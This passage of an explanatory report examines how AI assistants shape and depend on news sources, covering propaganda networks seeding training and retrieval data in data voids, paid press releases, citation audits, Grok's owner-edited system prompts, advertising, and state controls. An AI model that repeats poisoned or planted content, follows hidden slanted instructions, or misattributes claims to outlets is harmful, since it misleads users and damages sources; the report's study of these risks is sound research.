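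The experiment may be more relevant to data voids, since an invented yacht or an obscure village is a little like a trigger phrase in that hardly any other text mentions it. The experiment did not test false claims of that kind, so the connection needs further research. Such an attack would also be hard to notice. Tech Policy Press' *How to Manage Misinformation in Large Language Models* points out that an implanted behaviour may appear only on one topic or at one time, such as the week before an election. An auditor who tested other topics or times would miss it.

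### Paid text and the sources that assistants cite

Businesses have the same opportunity as governments. The Glassbridge firms also publish press releases for paying customers, and unlike many of the firms' other pages, these contain plain text that Common Crawl can archive. DFRLab found that Llama could reproduce, almost word for word, a release in which China's state television announced a documentary about the Iraq War. When given the names of companies from other releases, the model gave their phone numbers and web addresses.

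Issuing a press release is simpler than paying middlemen to edit Wikipedia, since no volunteer can delete it. DFRLab's test shows that paid text can get past a large developer's quality controls. It does not show that an assistant would recommend the company, and the model tested was already two generations old. The risk is probably greatest for small firms and niche products, because the seller may have written most of what is online about them.

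Researchers can study retrieval by checking which sites an assistant cites. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a hawkish Washington think tank, counted links to state-aligned media because, it says, there is no agreed standard for measuring bias in an answer (FDD, 2026). FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) partly attributes these links to access. Leading newspapers in democracies often charge readers or block AI companies' crawlers, while state media from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar are free. On this account, an assistant may cite a state outlet because the better source was unavailable, even if nobody tried to manipulate the assistant.

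Other tests suggest that such citations are a minority. Greene and Shapiro found that models cited reliable news far more often than the Pravda network, and that Gemini cited no Kremlin domains. In NPR's experiment, AI answers linked to state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as ordinary search results did. But Claude's failed answers cited these outlets more often than its successful answers did, so poor sources may have contributed to the errors.

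Counting links has weaknesses. GDI had to read Claude's answers to find their sources because Claude sometimes searched the web without listing what it had used. NPR also reports a Washington University in St. Louis study that found the cited sources did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries. Most of the unsupported claims had no citation, and a small fraction were fabricated. A link to a respected newspaper is therefore weak evidence that the newspaper published the claim beside it.

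### Reputable sources or the gaps between them

Most of the evidence suggests that attackers succeed on topics with little reliable coverage. Pravda citations appeared only in answers to narrow questions, error rates were highest where mainstream coverage was missing, and ordinary questions about Ukraine seldom produced propaganda. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes the institute's earlier research, which found hostile actors targeting topics with little authoritative information. This makes sense because an attacker would need to outweigh thousands of accurate reports on a major battle but might be the only source on a small village.

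Using a reputable outlet's name still helps propagandists fill those gaps. A pro-Russian network circulated a video that imitated the French magazine *Le Point* and claimed that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. When NPR asked Meta AI about this, its answer attributed the story to *Le Point*, which had never reported it, and included doubts only in the sixth paragraph. Demos warns of a similar tactic, in which propagandists place false material on credible-looking sites so that assistants will retrieve it.

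Some planted material does reach trusted sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found links to Pravda sites in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes on X. Since AI companies train on Wikipedia, one bad citation there could matter more than many pages on an unknown site. But the researchers in these audits all started from propaganda that was already online. Nobody planted the same false claim on a trusted site and an obscure one to compare how often assistants repeated it, so we don't know how much a site's reputation increases the chance of repetition.

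This bears on both hypotheses about quality. Good reporting seems to lower the success rate of attacks on the subjects it covers, including attacks on assistants that merely read it, but it also gives imitators a reputable name to use. It probably protects least on local subjects and in languages with fewer reliable sources. When Greene and Shapiro tested questions about voting in the 2026 US election with colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania, every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English. Assistants can sometimes make up for this by searching across languages. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR about an AI tool that found the only page debunking a conspiracy theory, which was in Turkish, and summarised it in English.

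## Control over AI assistants, and their effect on the sources they use

Outsiders can influence an assistant only through the text it draws on, but the company that runs it can change its answers directly, sometimes by editing a few lines of instructions. Such a change reaches every user at once. Assistants also affect their own sources, because people who get an answer from an assistant have less reason to visit the newspaper or encyclopedia it came from.

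### Who uses assistants, and who opens the sources

Simon (2026) reports in *AI is becoming an information gateway* that 51% of people in six countries surveyed since 2024 now use an AI system such as ChatGPT or Gemini every week. In the week before the latest survey, 38% had used one to get information, up from 11% in 2024. Only 9% had used one for news, though this was three times the 2024 share. More people, 57%, had seen an AI-written answer in their search results.

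Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) covers more countries and reports that 10% of people use chatbots for news weekly, but only 1% call AI their main source. Assistants have therefore become a common way to look things up, though most people still get their news elsewhere.

Across 27 countries, 4% of people said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news story, compared with 19% for search engines. Much of this gap exists because only 9% of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4% is a little under half of those users. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) gives a lower figure of one in four ChatGPT users.

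People may overstate how often they check sources. In March 2025 the Pew Research Center recorded the browsing of 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. Searches that produce summaries may need less follow-up, so the summaries may not have caused the whole difference.

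About three-quarters of those who use AI to answer factual questions trust the answers, but only 21% of people said they use AI because it is more reliable than other sources, while 64% cited speed and ease. An owner who made an assistant slightly less accurate would probably lose few customers, as long as it stayed quick.

### Errors in answers about the news

In 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity for a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) coordinated and the BBC led. The EBU's *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reports that 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem. Sourcing was seriously wrong in 31% of answers and accuracy in 20%. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because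 of poor sourcing. The broadcasters whose journalists graded the answers compete with assistants for audiences. An answer could also fail on attribution even if all its facts were right.

There seems to have been no full repeat in 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), which covers an event that July, still uses the 2025 figures. Other groups have tested newer systems in different ways:

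- Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI, in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections contained a factual error.
- Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots 2,100 questions drawn from the same day's BBC reporting. According to Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), accuracy varied substantially by region, and the chatbots coped badly with flawed questions.
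- Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* is the first report from a British fact-checking charity that put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. None repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions, but some gave outdated figures or applied one part of the UK's rules to all of it.

Error rates per answer can make an assistant seem less accurate than it is. If an answer makes 20 factual claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, the answer has a 33% chance of containing at least one error.

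Ordinary mistakes can also hide deliberate ones. Suppose 20% of an assistant's answers contain an error, and its owner then adds a slant that raises the figure to 21%. An auditor would need about 25,000 answers from before the change and another 25,000 from after it to have a good chance of noticing. A slant confined to one subject would be much easier to find, but only if the auditor tested that subject.

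Wrong attributions can harm the source as well. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports survey evidence that people's trust in an AI answer depends on which news organisations it cites. An assistant that attributes a false claim to a newspaper gains credibility from the newspaper's name and puts the newspaper's reputation at risk.

### What Grok's owner changed

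The best-documented cases of an owner's influence involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. A chatbot's system prompt is a set of instructions that the company adds to every conversation. In February 2025, users found that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction. On 14 May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim Musk has promoted, in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, and it began publishing its prompts.

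In July, Grok told a user that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day Grok's answer was low birth rates. The *New York Times* put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok and found that by 11 July more than half of its answers had moved to the right and about a third, mostly on social issues, to the left. That same week, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised.

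Musk said publicly which of Grok's answers he disliked, which makes the motive for the July changes unusually clear. Users noticed the cruder changes within hours because Grok posts its replies publicly on X. Measuring the broader shift to the right took a systematic test. A prompt can be changed back quickly, but at xAI that decision also rests with Musk. If a company instead trained a slant into the model's weights, users could not find it by reading the prompt.

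The episodes also show that an owner's control is incomplete. Musk complained in June 2025 that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it answered that right-wing political violence had been more common than left-wing violence since 2016. A model trained on a huge range of text will often give answers its owner disagrees with, and crude attempts to stop this can produce answers that embarrass the company.

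Musk's company xAI also launched an encyclopedia, Grokipedia, in October 2025, with about 885,000 articles that Grok had written or adapted from Wikipedia. Readers can suggest changes, but xAI's software accepts or rejects them. Harold Triedman and Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech found that Grokipedia cited unreliable sources more often than Wikipedia did, and that it cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront dozens of times.

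Other companies' assistants can pass on Grokipedia's content. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that ChatGPT had cited Grokipedia nine times in answers to just over a dozen questions. ChatGPT cited it on obscure subjects, such as Iranian institutions, but not when reporters asked about widely debunked falsehoods. The pattern is the same as with the Pravda network, except that Grokipedia belongs to a competitor of ChatGPT's developer.

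### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on the free plan and the cheapest paid one. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called advertising a "last resort". The company said it would label advertisements, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT said. It also ruled out advertisements near sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI over the decision, expected the first advertisements to follow these principles but feared that the company would come under growing financial pressure to abandon them.

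Users would struggle to tell if it did. In a 2024 experiment, Brian Tang and colleagues gave 179 people chatbots that worked product recommendations into some of their answers. Participants had difficulty spotting the advertising, and rated the answers more highly when it was unlabelled. Once they learned about the advertising, they called it manipulative.

Researchers could look for commercial influence the way Mayzlin and colleagues looked for fake hotel reviews. OpenAI's more expensive plans carried no advertisements, so if answers on the free plan favored advertisers over similar companies and answers on the expensive plans did not, money would be the likely reason. This test would miss a change that OpenAI made to every plan. Commercial influence would also be harder to reverse than the change at xAI, because removing a line from a prompt is free, while OpenAI would have to replace the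 income if it gave up advertising.

### Governments that set the terms

Since August 2023, China has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and to avoid content that could undermine the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, an assistant must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. Developers must also reject any source of training text if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. The limit on refusals gives companies a reason to train assistants to give approved answers, which users are less likely to notice than refusals.

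Refusals are still common. Jennifer Pan and Xu Xu asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. DeepSeek's model and Baidu's each refused about a third, while OpenAI's and Meta's refused fewer than 3%. Outsiders can partly reverse this control when a company releases its model's weights. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained further to answer questions on about 300 censored topics. DeepSeek's own app still has the original restrictions.

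In July 2025, President Trump used the US government's power as a customer by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI answers. It was partly a response to a real failure in 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images that misrepresented the race of historical figures. The order does not apply to what companies sell to the public, and they can comply largely by disclosing prompts and other documentation, which also helps outsiders. But the government decides what counts as neutral, and a company may change its model for everyone rather than maintain a separate one for officials. A later president could revoke the order more easily than companies could undo changes to their training.

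In June 2026 another government order asked companies to let officials examine their most advanced models before release, under a framework it called voluntary. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, to withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

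Nothing in that account suggests that officials wanted different answers about politics. But a government that can take a product off the market for 19 days could get them without asking openly. The withdrawal was public, but it would be much harder to see whether a company later softened its assistant's answers to avoid another one, especially as the administration was still refusing in November to release information about the framework.

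### Published rules, audits, competition and ownership

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version is built around five values, including honesty and faithfulness to what people intend. Like a broadcaster's stated purpose, the document gives critics a standard to judge by. However, OpenAI writes the rules, trains the models and decides whether they comply. The new version drops much of the earlier guidance on style and relies more on the model's judgement. This may produce better answers in unforeseen situations, but outsiders can test a specific rule more easily than a general value.

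Outside auditors can check whether companies follow such rules. Daily testing like Full Fact's can show roughly when an assistant's answers changed, which a single test cannot. But auditors who see only the answers must guess at the cause. According to Full Fact, the head of Microsoft's AI division has said there is now broad agreement that independent auditors should have access to companies' systems. Marchal, Chan and colleagues, who work at Google, similarly argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that people should trust AI systems only if others can check and disprove the systems' claims. They warn that human review could become obsolete as AI produces a growing share of knowledge.

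Competition makes some kinds of capture easier to spot, because anyone can ask several assistants the same question and see whether one answer differs from the rest. It can also reward restraint that customers care about. When OpenAI announced advertisements, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of them and advertised the difference during the Super Bowl. But people who choose an assistant for its speed won't necessarily leave over a slant they can't see, and competition offers little protection when a government pressures all the companies at once.

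Anthropic's ownership structure is meant to limit investors' influence. According to an October 2026 article in *Fortune* on the company's plan to sell shares to the public, a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. On almost everything else, the seven founders control 50.1% of the vote through a company they own together. This structure should make a hostile takeover like Musk's purchase of Twitter very difficult, but it gives much less protection against the founders, and the trust's powers can be amended. It also didn't prevent the withdrawal in June, because export controls apply to a company regardless of who owns it.

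### Fewer readers for the sources

Assistants can weaken good sources without anyone intending it. In October 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation reported that human visits to Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% in a year, a decline it had missed until it got better at recognising automated visits. It blamed AI answers in search results and younger people's preference for social video. Crawlers collecting material for AI companies had also raised its costs. Some of those companies now pay for fast access to Wikipedia's content, which helps cover those costs but does not replace volunteers, who usually start as readers.

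There is some evidence that contributors leave too. Liang Lyu and colleagues found in a 2025 study that after ChatGPT's launch, popular new Wikipedia articles on subjects ChatGPT covered well had larger drops in views and edits than other articles. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by about 25% within six months of the launch, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to ChatGPT or less use for it.

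News publishers have lost traffic faster. Visits from Google Search to more than 2,500 news sites fell by 33% in the year to November 2025, and by 38% in the United States, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited in The Nation Thailand's *Social media overtakes news websites as AI reshapes global media*. AI answers are probably part of the reason, but changes to Google's rankings and the move to video may also have contributed.

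Many publishers have responded by using a file on their site, robots.txt, to ask AI companies' crawlers to stay away. Nicolas Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues (2025) found that 60% of reputable news sites excluded at least one AI crawler, compared with 9% of misinformation sites. Suppose a crawler obeys these requests and starts with 100 sites of each kind, and every site that excludes any crawler excludes this one. It can read 40 reputable sites and 91 misinformation sites, so the reputable share falls from half to 31%. In practice, crawlers can ignore the requests, and AI companies can buy licences or filter out misinformation sites.

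Each publisher has a good reason to block crawlers, since it gains little from giving its work away. But when many publishers block them, assistants are left with worse material, especially on subjects that few reputable sites cover. Blocking removes good sources more than bad ones, because original reporting is worth protecting and propagandists benefit from giving their work away.

### When news no longer pays

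*The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025) models what happens when news producers lose visitors. Society has a stock of true information, *Q*, and a fraction *δ* of it goes out of date each period. Producers replace what is outdated with new reporting, which they fund by showing advertisements to visitors. A share *λ* of the time people spend looking for information goes through intermediaries such as search engines and AI assistants, and earns the producers nothing.

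Producers add information until another story would cost more than it brought in. If all information is true, the stock is stable when

*(1 − λ) × r(Q) = δQ*

where *r(Q)* is the amount of new information that producers would create if every reader came to them directly. (The general version raises the left-hand side to a power, which is 1 for the numbers below.) When the stock is very small, *r* is close to zero, because reporters need existing knowledge to work from. It rises as the stock grows, then falls because the easy stories have been done and extra information is worth less.

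To draw their charts, Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet use *δ* = 0.75 and *r(Q) = Q³e^(−0.6Q)*. Solving the equation with those values gives:

| Time spent with intermediaries | Stable stock of information | Stock below which it collapses |
|---|---|---|
| **20%** | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| **40%** | 5.0 | 2.1 |
| **50%** | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| **51%** | 0 | Any |

The stock shrinks gradually until intermediaries take half of people's time, and then the system fails. As their share approaches that level, the stock becomes less able to recover from shocks. At a 20% share, it could recover from a shock that destroyed three-quarters of it, but at 50% it could not recover from losing a tenth. Reducing the share to 20% after a collapse would not help if the stock had fallen below 1.5. These numbers, including the 50% threshold, are illustrative and not forecasts.

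More accurate assistants could make the problem worse. Errors now give people a reason to consult the original source, which brings producers some money. AI also makes reporting cheaper, which should increase the supply, but it spreads each story faster, so publishing first is worth less. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cannot say which effect is larger.

They then let producers lie. A lie costs a fraction *θ* as much as the truth, and a share *ω* of readers can recognise and ignore lies. If both groups of readers value new information equally, nobody lies when *ω + θ ≥ 1*. This condition is just met when half of readers can spot lies and a lie costs half as much as the truth. If AI cuts the cost of a lie to 40% of the cost of the truth, 56% of new information is false, using the same values as in the charts. The share of readers who can spot lies would have to rise from 50% to 60% to drive lies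 out again.

The model is most relevant to commercial news. It leaves out subscriptions, licence fees and volunteers, and producers in it have no reputation to lose. It also treats AI companies' behaviour as fixed. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suggest that a monopolist might avoid taking so many readers that its sources closed, while competing companies might not.

### Assistants as cheap checkers

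Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet suspect that AI will reduce the share of readers who can recognise lies, but they call this an open question. Assistants might instead make checking so easy that far more people do it. In the inspection game, sources lie less when checking is easier, so honest sources would face less competition from dishonest ones.

An NPR experiment comparing chatbots with search engines supports this. Chatbots failed to challenge a false claim in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%, while the first page of search results failed to do so in 18 of 120 cases, or 15% (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*).

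The Reuters Institute found that 33% of people who use chatbots for news have asked one to assess whether a source is reliable. This use ranks highly in Turkey and Hong Kong, where the press is less free, and in Hungary, where few people trust the news. People who click through from chatbots are more likely than search users to say they want to verify a story.

Assistants can also change people's minds. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and colleagues, people's belief in a conspiracy theory they had endorsed fell by about 20% after a conversation with a chatbot, and the effect lasted at least two months. But this ability would also be valuable to anyone who captured an assistant. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested political persuasion by chatbots on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

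Institutions can also use AI to check their own content with less effort. Sina Semnani and colleagues (2025) built a tool that uses language models to search Wikipedia for statements that contradict each other. They estimated that at least 3.3% of facts in the English edition conflict with another fact there. Experienced editors who used the tool found about 65% more contradictions in the same amount of time. Volunteers often missed small, plausible errors of this kind in Magnus's tests. The tool would still miss a planted falsehood that contradicts nothing else on the site.

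Fear of fakes may also lead readers to return to trusted sources. Filipe Campante and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* that showed some readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones. These readers trusted news less, including the *Süddeutsche*, but visited its site slightly more often. Five months later, subscribers in this group were about a third less likely to have cancelled. The participants already read a good newspaper, so the result may not apply to people who don't.

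Assistants are still limited as fact-checkers when they have little evidence. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test of 15 models on more than 6,000 claims rated by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The task was demanding because the models had to choose the exact rating out of six. They did poorly, even with web search, but improved when researchers gave them selected evidence. In a study by Morgan Wack and colleagues, which Abu-Fadel also describes, models rejected 93% of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76% of those that none had. Assistants can repeat a fact-checker's work to millions of people at almost no cost, but the original fact-checking still needs funding.
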